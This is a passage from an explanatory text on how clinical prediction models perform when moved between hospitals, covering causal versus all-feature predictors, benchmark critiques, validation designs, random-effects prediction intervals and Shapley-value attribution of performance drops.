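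Nastl and Hardt say their findings do not contradict the theorem. They doubt its assumptions hold in data like these, and they think advocates of causal methods should now produce real datasets where the methods succeed. They suggest two candidate tasks: predicting which pneumonia patients would die if treated at home, where asthma misleadingly appeared to lower the risk, and predicting death in hospital when record-keeping changes. Nestor and colleagues studied the second task by training models on MIMIC records from 2001 and 2002 and testing them on later years. When the hospital changed its information system in 2008, models using the raw records became much worse. Models using broader clinical concepts, which group different measurements of the same bodily quantity, remained surprisingly accurate. This supports causal modelling only if those concepts reflect causes, which Nastl and Hardt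 leave open.

### How much has to change

One reply is that the differences between the domains were too mild for causal features to show their value. The toxin example makes this precise. At a new hospital, the predictor that uses both inputs misses Y by

Y − (X1 + X2)/2 = [(1 − a)X1 + (2 − a)e − u]/2,

so its expected squared error is ((1 − a)² + (2 − a)² + 1)/4.

| Marker's response to the disease (a) | Error using the cause only | Error using both inputs |
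|---|---|---|
| 1 (first hospital) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 3.5 |

The model with both inputs is still more accurate when the response falls by half. It loses its advantage only when *a* drops below about 0.38 or rises above 2.62. The theorem and the benchmark results can therefore both be correct. The theorem covers every possible change, including those in the last two rows, while a benchmark contains only the changes between its particular domains. If those changes resemble the second row, a model that uses all the features will be more accurate.

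Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the unstable correlations in many popular benchmarks don't change enough to do harm, so the benchmarks can't measure the benefit of removing such correlations. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states that for a test to be reliable, the correlation between the outcome and the non-causal features must reverse or become much weaker in the new domain.

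The criticism is sound if the aim is to find out whether a method removes unstable correlations. But a hospital wants to know which model will do better on its patients, and if most real moves to a new place bring only mild changes, a benchmark with mild changes is the right guide. Correlations can reverse, as in the example of the two dementia clinics with opposite prescribing habits, but that example was also invented. The disagreement is largely about how common such reversals are in practice.

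Mild changes also can't explain everything that Nastl and Hardt found. In the toxin example, the causal predictor's error never changes, while the other predictor's error rises from 0.5 to 0.875 when a falls by half. But in seven of the real tasks, the models with all the features lost less accuracy than the causal ones, so some other assumption must have failed.

### Missing and badly measured causes

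In response to this kind of evidence, Reddy and colleagues attribute the results to hidden common causes of the inputs and the outcome. If these hidden causes differ between places, the causal predictor's guarantee no longer holds.

An unrecorded cause of the outcome is enough by itself to reproduce the puzzling result. Suppose that diet, which nobody records, raises the average severity of the disease by 1 at a new hospital, and that a is still 1. The error of the causal predictor doubles from 1 to 2. The error of the predictor with both inputs rises only from 0.5 to 0.75, because the blood marker responds to the added severity whatever caused it. So the predictor that uses an effect of the outcome is more accurate and also loses less accuracy at the new hospital.

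In a simulation by Reddy and colleagues, the outcome rises with an input X within every environment, but the environments differ in the average level of a hidden cause of both X and the outcome. A regression on the pooled data wrongly found that the outcome falls as X rises, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Invariant risk minimization did no better. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment, such as its average and spread, recovered the right direction, and adding a variable related to the hidden cause improved the predictions further.

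They conclude that stable relationships alone aren't enough, and that a model sometimes has to learn relationships specific to each environment. This strategy differs from looking for features that work identically everywhere. A new hospital may still be able to use it, because it can calculate the average and spread of its inputs before it has any outcomes.

Measurement error can have a similar effect. Suppose both hospitals record exposure to the toxin with a random error whose variance is 1. The best prediction from the recorded value alone is half that value, with an error of 1.5. At a hospital where true exposure has a variance of 4, the same formula has an error of 2.25. The disease works the same way there and the recording is equally accurate, but the recorded exposure has a different relationship with the outcome.

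A causal relationship can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which may improve results much more in Tennessee than in California. Biological effects, such as that of a toxin on an organ, may vary less than effects in schools. This is less likely for outcomes such as readmission, which depend on how a health system works.

Butler and colleagues nonetheless favour building clinical models around stable predictors, though they consider shifts in hidden common causes especially important. Their advice to design each model for its particular problem fits the evidence better than a general rule to use only causes.

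### Failures that an average conceals

A model that performs well on average in a new place can still fail many of the people there. In the MIT News article *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the model with the best average performance "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". Her claim is based on *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

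On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on the original data also tend to be more accurate on new data. Some researchers take this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. To test that view, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained hundreds or thousands of models for each dataset. They then used an algorithm to search the new data for a subset where the pattern reverses, with models that are more accurate on the original data being less accurate on the subset.

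Researchers trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections to recognise whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the test images, the correlation between a model's accuracy on the original collections and its accuracy on the fifth was 0.86. In a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the test images, the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the original collections tended to do worse. For models detecting tumours in tissue slides from two hospitals, the correlation also changed from positive to negative in subsets of roughly a quarter and two fifths of the images.

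The percentages that Ghassemi quotes appear to come from the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. They range from 6% for a collection of photographs and drawings to 75% for the X-rays (a rounder figure for the same 55,000 images). A correlation of −0.3 means that better models tend to do somewhat worse on the subset, but the best model isn't necessarily the worst one there, so her wording is stronger than these results support.

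The correlation also doesn't show how much accuracy the better models lose. One model could be 15 percentage points more accurate than another on 23% of the images and 2 points less accurate on the remaining 77%, and it would still be about 2 points more accurate overall. If all the models differed in this way, the correlation would be negative on most of the images, but a hospital might reasonably accept the small loss for the large gain. It might decide otherwise if the loss fell on patients with a dangerous condition.

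Since the algorithm looks for subsets with a reversed pattern, it could be finding them only by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used one group of models to choose the images and another to measure the correlation. Random subsets kept the positive pattern, and in subsets of the images that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero. Some of the X-ray subset also makes medical sense. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged central part of the chest.

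The study is a good reason to distrust a single average, but it did not compare causal models with ordinary ones. Models that avoid shortcuts might do better on these subsets or worse on everyone. Nastl and Hardt's results don't show which is true either, because their main comparison uses average accuracy over a whole held-out domain.

### Using causes without discarding everything else

Some recent methods reduce a model's reliance on non-causal features instead of removing them. Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-CaRe*, estimate a causal graph from medical data and then train a model to minimise

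prediction error + λ · (average contribution of the non-causal features).

With λ = 0, this is ordinary training, and as λ grows, the model relies less on those features. Bhasker and colleagues concede that a strict focus on causes can exclude informative biomarkers and make diagnosis less precise. Their set of approved features includes some that don't cause the outcome but share a hidden cause with it, since these can serve as proxies for the hidden cause.

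In the toxin example, a penalty that halved the weight on the blood marker would give the predictor (3·X1 + X2)/4. Its error is 0.625 at the first hospital, 0.844 when a = 0.5 and 1.125 when a = 0. It has a lower error than both of the other predictors in the middle case, and its error is close to that of the better one in the other two. But the right penalty depends on how much the new hospital differs, which developers may not know when they set it.

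*CAFE* (2026) reports encouraging results for another compromise, which uses an approximate causal graph to guide how new features are built. On US census data, its models kept 91.4% to 95.2% of their performance when they moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018. In two of the three moves, features from a rival method based on correlations did worse than the original features.

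These figures come from the method's own developers. The share of performance that a model keeps can also be misleading. A model that falls from 0.80 to 0.72 keeps 90% of its performance, while one that falls from 0.70 to 0.65 keeps 93% but is less accurate in both places.

A hospital with some outcome data of its own can use it to choose between models. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation for linear models. It uses a simplified graph of skin cancer with two causes and two symptoms, where one symptom looks different on different skin tones. The causes form a stable set of inputs. If the other symptom looks the same in both populations, the causes plus that symptom form a second stable set, which may predict better. Developers may not know whether that symptom is stable, but a small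 sample of local patients can help them decide.

Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of patients needed to pick the better model grows in proportion to one divided by the difference in error between the candidate models at the new hospital. With far fewer patients, no method can reliably pick the better one. In the toxin example, the difference is 0.125 when a = 0.5 and 0.02 when a = 0.4, so choosing between the models takes about six times as many patients when a = 0.4. A wrong choice also matters much less in that case, because it adds only 0.02 to the hospital's error.

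## How to test a performance claim across hospitals and countries

A graph or list of causes can't show in advance whether a particular model will work in a new place, so somebody has to test it. Developers often call a model "robust", but to make that claim testable they need to specify the sites it covers, the differences between sites it allows for, the measure of performance, and the drop in performance users would tolerate.

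For a sepsis model with an AUC of 0.80 at its development hospitals, a testable claim might be: "At nine in ten English hospitals with an emergency department, the AUC for adults will be at least 0.75, even where doctors order lactate tests twice as often as at the development hospitals." If R(s) is the score at site s, the claim is

P(R(s) ≥ 0.80 − 0.05) ≥ 0.9, for a site s drawn at random from the target hospitals.

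A claim about average performance across hospitals would be weaker, because high scores at some hospitals could make up for low scores at others. Testing a sample of hospitals could refute a stronger claim about every hospital, but could not establish it.

Researchers often use looser criteria. Van Calster and colleagues report that some call a model validated if the 95% confidence interval at the new site includes the original AUC, or if the new AUC is above 0.7 or 0.8. They see no scientific basis for either rule, and the interval rule makes a model more likely to pass when the test is small. Suppose the original AUC was 0.80 and a test at a new hospital gives 0.72. If the test is small, with a standard error of 0.05, the interval runs from 0.62 to 0.82 and the model passes. A larger test with a standard error of 0.01 would give an interval from 0.70 to 0.74, and the model would fail. Requiring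 the whole interval to lie above the lowest acceptable AUC is safer, because a model will then usually fail a small test.

Calibration needs a criterion of its own, because it usually varies more between places than AUC does.

Several test designs can provide evidence for such a claim:

| Test | Data needed | What a pass supports | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out one site at a time | Records from several sites, with the same fields | Models built this way work at an unseen site of the same kind | Other kinds of site, and later years |
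| Predict the site from the inputs | Inputs from at least two sites; no outcomes | The inputs carry little trace of the site | Whether the same inputs mean the same risk |
| Compare similar and dissimilar patients | Outside records with outcomes, and a measure of similarity to the development patients | The score holds for patients like the original ones, or for both groups | Patients who are missing from the outside records |
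| Search for the worst subgroup | One test set in which the practice of concern varies | The model withstands a change of a stated size in that practice | Anything that never happens in the test set |

### Holding out one hospital or country

Developers with records from ten hospitals can fit a model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each hospital has been the test site. Statisticians call this internal–external cross-validation, and Van Calster and colleagues recommend it for measuring how much performance varies.

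Every step that learns from data, including choosing inputs and filling in missing values, has to leave out the test hospital. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, held out Dutch heart centres one at a time and fitted their method for filling in missing values only to training data from the other centres. *ARMD-Predict* (2026), which covers models that predict antibiotic resistance before culture results arrive, reports an AUC for each hospital, but every hospital also contributed training data. The AUCs are therefore relevant to those hospitals but can't show how the models would perform at a hospital that contributed no data.

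Developers should hold out the kind of unit the claim is about, whether hospitals or countries. Hospitals in one country often share coding rules and treatment guidelines, so a model can learn a held-out hospital's rules and guidelines from the others. To test a claim about new countries, developers need to hold out whole countries, as Giustini and colleagues did with their self-harm model.

After the test, developers normally refit the model on all ten hospitals and release that version. The ten scores belong to ten earlier, slightly different models, so strictly speaking the test evaluates the procedure for building the model. The released model has more training data and will often do at least as well, but nobody has tested it at an unseen hospital.

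Holding out a hospital also doesn't test the model on later patients. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) trained models on data up to each of a series of dates and tested them on every later period. It used six sources of medical data and found that, in several datasets, a random split overstated how well a model would perform after deployment. Such tests are rare, and none of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning in health took time into account. Developers can combine the two designs, for example by training on other hospitals' records up to 2022 and testing on the held-out hospital's records from 2023 onwards.

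### Checking whether the inputs reveal the site

One check is to train a second model to predict which site a record comes from, using the same inputs as the clinical model. Researchers test this second model on new patients and compare its performance with always guessing the most common site. For two sites, an AUC near 0.5 means the model can't tell them apart. When Giustini and colleagues ran this check, their second model nearly always identified the country, so the clinical model might have been relying on national coding habits.

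A high score is only a warning, because hospitals can differ for harmless reasons. For example, age alone would distinguish a children's hospital from a general one. To find out whether the clinical model benefits from information about the site, researchers can compare its AUC over all patients with its AUC within each site. This information can raise the overall AUC but not the AUC within a site, as in the example of Sweden and Romania.

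A low score can also mislead. The second model is often a logistic regression, in which the predicted probability can only rise or only fall as an input increases. Suppose patients at two hospitals have the same average blood pressure, but the values are much more spread out at one of them. Very high and very low pressures then come mostly from that hospital, but a logistic regression on blood pressure would miss this. A more flexible model would find the difference. But even a flexible model can't detect a change in P(Y | X), because it doesn't use the outcome, so the score would still be low for two hospitals with identical patients but different definitions of sepsis.

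*Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (2026) applies similar checks to individual patients instead of hospitals. In one intensive-care task, a model given only the hour of the stay and the number of measurements reached an AUC of 0.761 on new patients. Adding the clinical values raised it by 0.018. Developers could run the same comparison across hospitals. If a model without clinical values does nearly as well as the full model, the full model's score depends largely on how staff work, which may differ elsewhere.

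### Comparing similar and dissimilar patients

When a model's score falls at another hospital, the reason may be a fault in the model or a different mix of patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 elsewhere. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised the 0.64 to 0.68, so about a third of the fall came from testing the models on patients who were more similar to one another.

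Azizmalayeri and colleagues measure how closely each outside patient resembles the development patients. They use an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. They train it only on development patients, so it reconstructs the records of unfamiliar kinds of patients less accurately, and the size of the error shows how much a patient differs. Another hospital can use the trained network without receiving the development patients' records.

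One study tested models that predict death within 30 days of transcatheter aortic valve implantation, in which doctors insert a new heart valve through a catheter. The data covered 10,693 patients at the five largest centres in a Dutch registry. In each round, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to patients from four centres, then tested it on other patients from those centres and on patients from the fifth. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better.

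To find out whether the model still worked for the original kind of patient, they gave more weight to outside patients who resembled the development patients. This is importance weighting applied to the test data instead of the training data. Before weighting, the model did worse at Hospitals 1, 3, 4 and 5 than in the internal test. Weighting reduced or removed the gap at Hospitals 1, 3 and 4, which suggests that the gap there came mainly from a different mix of patients. The gap remained at Hospital 5.

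If the model is going to be used at the outside hospital, the unusual patients count as well. The researchers therefore set a threshold that 90% of development patients met and divided each hospital's patients into similar and dissimilar groups. The Brier score of a whole hospital is the average of the two groups' scores, weighted by size:

Brier(all) = share similar · Brier(similar) + share dissimilar · Brier(dissimilar).

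The model performed much worse on the dissimilar patients at all five hospitals. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that Hospitals 2 and 3, where this group was small, could use the model if it withheld predictions for these patients. At Hospitals 1, 4 and 5, where the group was larger, they would adapt the model before using it.

These results rest on few deaths. Mortality ranged from 2.7% to 3.9%, or between 45 and 81 deaths per hospital. At Hospital 4, the researchers report a sharp rise in error among the least similar tenth of patients, but that group is about 200 people and would include only eight deaths at the hospital's average rate. The Brier score also tends to be higher where more patients die, so higher mortality could explain part of the gap between similar and dissimilar patients. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the AUC differed between the groups too.

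The researchers suggest that P(Y | X) may be different at Hospital 5, citing its lower mortality (2.8% after weighting, compared with 3.4% at the other four hospitals). But lower mortality should have improved the Brier score. A model that gave everyone a risk of 3.4% would score 0.033 where 3.4% of patients die and 0.026 where 2.7% do. The extra error at Hospital 5 must therefore come from which patients died rather than how many, and with only 45 deaths it could be due to chance.

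The method has other limits. Reconstruction error doesn't reflect which inputs matter for the outcome, so a patient can count as dissimilar because of an unusual but irrelevant value. Weighting can't represent kinds of patients that the outside hospital never sees. If a gap remains after weighting, further tests are needed to identify the mechanism that changed.

### Searching for the worst subgroup

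Developers with data from only one hospital can still ask how badly the model would do if a particular practice changed. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, start by sorting the variables into those whose distribution must stay fixed (Z), those that may change (W) and the rest (V). The joint distribution is then

P(V | W, Z) · P(W | Z) · P(Z),

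and only P(W | Z) may change. Next they choose a fraction q and search the test data for the subgroup of that size with the highest average error. They may select patients only by W and Z, and Z must have the same distribution in the subgroup as in the whole test set. If μ(W, Z) is the average error for a kind of patient and h(W, Z) is the share of that kind to include, the task is to

maximise (1/q) · E[h(W, Z) · μ(W, Z)], subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z] = q.

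Suppose a test set has 500 patients under 65 and 500 older ones, and doctors ordered a blood test for 100 in each group. A model's error rates are:

| | Test ordered | No test |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 10% | 2% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 6% |

The model is wrong for 62 of the 1,000 patients, or 6.2%. To find the worst 40% while keeping the age mix fixed, we take 200 patients from each age group, including all 100 who had the test and 100 who did not. The model is wrong for 38 of these 400 patients, or 9.5%. If the age mix could change too, the worst 400 would include 300 older patients and the error would be 10.5%, but that figure would combine the effects of more testing and an older population.

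The 9.5% is an upper limit for any hospital that meets three conditions. Its patients must have the same age distribution as the test set. Within each age group, neither tested nor untested patients can be more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as common as in the test set. The model's error for each kind of patient must also be the same as in the test set.

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria applied the method to a sepsis model, using data on 10,000 emergency patients from one hospital. They held demographics and disease status fixed and let the ordering of a laboratory test vary. A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but ordered the test for 23% of them, compared with 11% at the first. The worst-case subgroup, 39% of the first hospital's patients, also had an ordering rate of 23%. The model was less accurate at the second hospital than at the first, and its estimated accuracy on the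 subgroup was close to that lower figure. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one comparison between two related hospitals that were known to differ mainly in test ordering.

The search also showed that the model would do worst at hospitals that test patients widely instead of selectively, but doubling the rate at which tests were ordered reduced accuracy only slightly. Subbaswamy and colleagues suggest that regulators could use such findings to write warning labels for models.

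Accuracy is a poor measure for this purpose. Only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, and the method kept disease status fixed, so a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be 97.9% accurate in every subgroup and appear perfectly stable. The researchers partly dealt with this by comparing their model with qSOFA, a simple bedside score. qSOFA was less accurate in every worst-case subgroup.

The method can't evaluate events that are missing from the data, so emergency-department records can't show how a model would perform in intensive care. Evaluating small subgroups also takes a lot of data, because the standard error is roughly inversely proportional to the subgroup's size.

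### From the tested sites to a new one

Once a model has been tested at several hospitals, the scores have to be turned into a prediction for another one. The usual tool is a random-effects model, which Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009) examine in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*. The measured score yᵢ at site i is

yᵢ = θᵢ + eᵢ, with θᵢ ~ N(μ, τ²) and eᵢ ~ N(0, sᵢ²).

Here θᵢ is the score that site i would find with unlimited patients, and eᵢ is its sampling error. The true scores vary around a mean μ with standard deviation τ. A confidence interval for μ describes the average site. A manager at a new hospital needs the range in which that hospital's own score is likely to fall, which is a prediction interval. Higgins and colleagues proposed the formula

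μ̂ ± t · √(τ̂² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error of the estimated mean μ̂, and t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom for k sites.

Suppose ten hospitals have a mean AUC of 0.80, with a standard error of 0.015 and a between-site standard deviation of 0.04. The 95% confidence interval for the mean is 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.015, or about 0.77 to 0.83. The 95% prediction interval for a new hospital, using a t value of 2.31, is 0.80 ± 2.31 × √(0.04² + 0.015²), or about 0.70 to 0.90.

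Under the same model, a new hospital has about a 14% chance of an AUC below 0.75. The sepsis claim at the start of this section allowed 10%, so these results don't support it, even though the whole confidence interval for the mean is above 0.75. Testing 100 hospitals of the same size would narrow the confidence interval to between 0.79 and 0.81. The prediction interval would still run from 0.72 to 0.88, because testing more hospitals doesn't reduce the differences between them.

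Real models show the same contrast. The table's covid-19 figures come from Van Calster and colleagues, and the others come from *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* (Riley, Ensor and colleagues, 2016).

| Model and test data | Measure | Average (95% confidence interval, where given) | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK2, 364 general practices | AUC | 0.83 (0.826 to 0.833) | 0.76 to 0.88 |
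| Deep vein thrombosis, 12 studies | Expected cases ÷ observed cases | 1.02 (0.79 to 1.32) | 0.38 to 2.72 |
| Death from covid-19, 24 cohorts in 16 countries | AUC | 0.77 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Death from covid-19, same cohorts | Observed deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.65 | 0.23 to 1.89 |

On average, the thrombosis model predicted almost exactly the right number of cases. In a new population, however, it might predict less than half or more than twice the number that occur.

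The intervals for AUC are lopsided because AUC can't exceed 1, and analysts often work with ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)) to keep the intervals within that limit. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026), a review of models for fertility treatment, does this and also reports prediction intervals. Calculated this way, the interval for the ten hospitals would be about 0.68 to 0.88.

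A 95% prediction interval also doesn't reliably cover 95% of new sites. In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026) found in simulations that the formula covers too few new sites on average when few sites have been tested. Other methods reach 95% on average, but with few sites, many individual intervals cover nearly all new sites while others cover far fewer than 95%. Readers can't tell from a published interval which kind it is.

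The most important assumption is that the new site resembles a random draw from the same population as the tested ones. Higgins and colleagues express this as exchangeability, meaning that before seeing the results, we expect the sites' scores to differ but have no reason to expect any particular site to score higher or lower. That might be reasonable for another hospital of the same type in the same country, but not for a hospital abroad that is known to use a different definition of the disease or to leave half of the data fields empty. Hospitals that share data for research may also be better staffed or keep better records than those that don't.

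Ten hospitals in one country provide no information about how much scores vary between countries. To estimate that variation, researchers need data from several countries, and each country counts as one observation. With three countries, there is only one degree of freedom (k − 2), and t is 12.7. If the standard deviation between countries were 0.04, the prediction interval would be wider than the range from 0 to 1. With ten countries, t falls to 2.31, but few studies include that many.

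### What a pass permits

If a model passes these tests, its developers can say that it will probably reach a stated score at hospitals like those tested, using the same definitions and in conditions similar to those of the test years. Van Calster and colleagues argue that developers should never call a model "validated", because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. In their view, good results from dozens of varied locations would be reassuring but wouldn't guarantee good performance at the next one.

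One example of change over time is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, starting in 2001, its average predicted risk early on was 5.6%, while 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, while 2.8% died. Its AUC did not decline steadily over the same years.

*External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) makes the more radical proposal that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it, and repeat the test regularly. The hospital would start with past records, then run the model in silent mode, in which staff compare its predictions with what happens but don't use them for treatment. The hospital could then adjust the model with the data collected in this phase.

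Their case rests partly on how outside test data are chosen. Researchers often use whatever records they can get, and these may not resemble the patients at any hospital that wants the model. Many models also have inputs that reflect how a hospital works. If a model for predicting readmissions did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, Youssef and colleagues would find that suspicious. They add that staff at different hospitals may respond differently to the same prediction, which only a local study can reveal. (Silent mode can't reveal this either, since staff don't act on the predictions.)

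The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend testing a model locally before a hospital uses it and monitoring it afterwards. The two sides disagree mainly about whether tests at other hospitals are still worth doing, and there are good reasons to think they are.

A hospital has to choose a model before it can test it locally. Riley and colleagues complain that there are many published models but little evidence about which are reliable. Few hospitals could try them all, so the obvious way to draw up a shortlist is to use results from many other sites. Mansmann (2025) notes that the TRIPOD-AI reporting guideline requires developers to refer to competing models and justify making a new one, which would also help hospitals choose.

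Local testing also requires substantial resources. Health Education England's *4.3 Local validation* reports that interviewees doubted whether every healthcare setting could sustain it. Clinicians may resist the extra work, and some lack the specialist knowledge to judge a model. The interviewees suggested giving the task to local specialists, such as clinical scientists, or to central bodies. *Establishing a validation infrastructure for imaging* reports that privacy rules, intellectual property and the different technical requirements of each model make local testing harder. It proposes that large medical centres first run algorithms on local data outside their clinical systems.

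Small hospitals may have too few patients to test a model locally. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a test needs at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome. For the Dutch heart-valve model, with a death rate of 3.3%, 100 deaths would require about 3,000 patients. The largest centre had 2,672 between 2013 and 2023, too few for even one adequate local test in 11 years. *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* (van Maurik, Doodeman and colleagues, 2024) notes that many models come from specialist centres but may be most useful in general hospitals, where good data for testing them are scarce.

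A small hospital can get more from its own data by combining them with results from elsewhere. Under the random-effects model, the best estimate for one site is

λ · (average of all sites) + (1 − λ) · (the site's own score), with λ = s²/(s² + τ²),

where s is the standard error of the site's own score. Suppose the average elsewhere is 0.80, τ is 0.04, and a small hospital measures an AUC of 0.70 with a standard error of 0.06. Then λ is 0.69 and the best estimate is 0.77. If a large hospital measured the same 0.70 with a standard error of 0.02, λ would be 0.2 and the estimate 0.72. The small hospital relies mostly on other sites and the large one mostly on itself. This works only if the hospital is exchangeable with the others, so a hospital with unusual patients or practices still needs more data of its own.

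Researchers still argue for both kinds of test. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) want journals to treat robustness checks and external validation as benchmarks for publication. Van Calster and colleagues had questioned such a requirement two years earlier because it may encourage researchers to report one favourable result from a single place. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) introduce the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials and argue for evaluating AI locally. The Dutch study of 2026 keeps external validation but interprets the results according to where the model will be used.

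Good results across many similar sites are a reason for a hospital to shortlist a model and run it silently, but they don't justify switching on its alerts at the developer's threshold. The Epic sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds at Michigan and Emory to catch the same share of cases.

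## How to find out why performance changed

If a hospital runs a sepsis model silently and measures an AUC of 0.75 instead of the published 0.85, it doesn't yet know whether to retrain the model, repair a data feed or choose another model. It makes sense to check for mistakes in building, testing or applying the model before looking for differences in patients or care.

### Explanations to rule out first

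Overfitting is the easiest cause to check. An overfitted model does badly on any new patients, including those at its own hospital. If the AUC is also 0.75 in new patients from the original hospital, moving the model didn't cause the drop.

Leakage is information in the data that gives away the outcome but that staff wouldn't have when they use the model. A sepsis dataset might follow patients with sepsis from admission until its onset, and everyone else until discharge. Patients usually come off a ventilator late in a stay, so a record of this in that dataset would suggest that the patient didn't have sepsis. Treatment records can also leak information. If doctors gave antibiotics because they already suspected sepsis, the model can learn to detect their suspicion. The same patient can also end up in both the training and the test data. This happened with CheXNet, a model for reading chest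 X-rays, because its developers first split their data by image rather than by patient. They corrected the split, but the model still did worse at other hospitals, so other causes can remain after one mistake is fixed.

Hospitals may also give equivalent laboratory tests different codes, or report the same test in different units. A model that expects glucose in millimoles per litre but receives it in milligrams per decilitre gets values 18 times too large. Hospitals may define the same outcome differently too. An earlier version of the Epic sepsis model did worse in an outside test at least partly because the testers defined sepsis more carefully. Scoring the same patients under both definitions, as Dutta and colleagues did, shows how much of a gap comes from the definition.

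Software that prepares a model's inputs often keeps a log of how it calculated them, which can help find such mismatches. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes using these logs to build tests of the model. Today the logs mainly trigger data-quality alerts, which don't show whether a problem affects the model's performance.

Finally, the model may predict something other than what its users need to know. The pneumonia model described earlier estimated the risk of death with hospital care, but doctors deciding whom to admit needed to know the risk at home. Its developers stated the assumption that patients at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home. Later researchers corrected the weight for asthma by hand, but for patients without asthma the model still estimated the risk with hospital care.

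### Replacing one mechanism at a time

If these checks don't explain the drop, the next step is to work out which mechanisms differ and how much each contributes. *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for tracing a change in data back to particular mechanisms. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) adapts the idea to changes in performance. The two problems differ because a large change in the data may not affect a particular model at all, while a small one may do a lot of harm.

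The method starts by splitting the joint distribution into one factor per variable, following the causal graph. It then considers imaginary hospitals that take some mechanisms from the new site and the rest from the old one. If C is the set of mechanisms taken from the new site, the imaginary hospital's distribution is

P_C(V) = Π P_new(Vᵢ | paᵢ) for i in C × Π P_old(Vᵢ | paᵢ) for i not in C.

No hospital combines the old hospital's patients with the new hospital's testing practices, so the model's performance under that combination has to be estimated by reweighting the old hospital's records. Suppose doctors order a lactate test for 20% of patients at the old hospital and 60% of similar patients at the new one. Each tested patient from the old hospital gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each untested patient gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. If the model is wrong for 10% of tested patients and 5% of untested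 ones, its error rate is 6% at the old hospital and 8% after weighting. The change in testing alone adds two percentage points to the error rate.

With many variables, researchers can't read these weights off a simple table. Zhang and colleagues train two classifiers to guess which site a record came from. One uses the variable and its direct causes, and the other uses only the causes. The weight is then

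w = odds(new site | variable and causes) / odds(new site | causes),

adjusted, for a variable with no causes in the graph, only for the number of records from each site. To replace several mechanisms at once, they multiply the weights. Their version assumes a measure that averages an error over individual patients. AUC compares pairs of patients, so it needs a weight for each pair, which is the product of the two patients' weights.

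The last step is to divide the total loss among the mechanisms. In an invented case, the new hospital measures patients differently and has a different treatment policy:

| Mechanisms taken from the new hospital | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.85 |
| Measurement only | 0.83 |
| Treatment policy only | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.75 |

If measurement changes first, it costs 0.02 and the policy then costs 0.08. If the policy changes first, each costs 0.05. Neither order is more correct than the other, so the method averages them:

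measurement = ½(0.02 + 0.05) = 0.035

policy = ½(0.08 + 0.05) = 0.065.

These averages are Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a joint payoff among players. They add up to the total change, here 0.10. A mechanism that is the same at both sites gets zero, and one that improves performance gets the opposite sign from one that worsens it. Shapley values take a lot of computation when there are many mechanisms, because n mechanisms require scores for 2ⁿ combinations.

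A change's Shapley value can differ from the AUC gained by reversing that change. Alone, the change in measurement lowers the AUC by 0.02 and the change in treatment policy lowers it by 0.05. Together they lower it by a further 0.03, which the method divides equally between them by convention. If the new hospital went back to the old way of measuring but kept its treatment policy, the AUC would rise from 0.75 to 0.80. That gain of 0.05 is larger than the measurement change's Shapley value of 0.035. A manager comparing repairs therefore needs the four AUCs as well as the two Shapley values.

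### Attribution on records and scans

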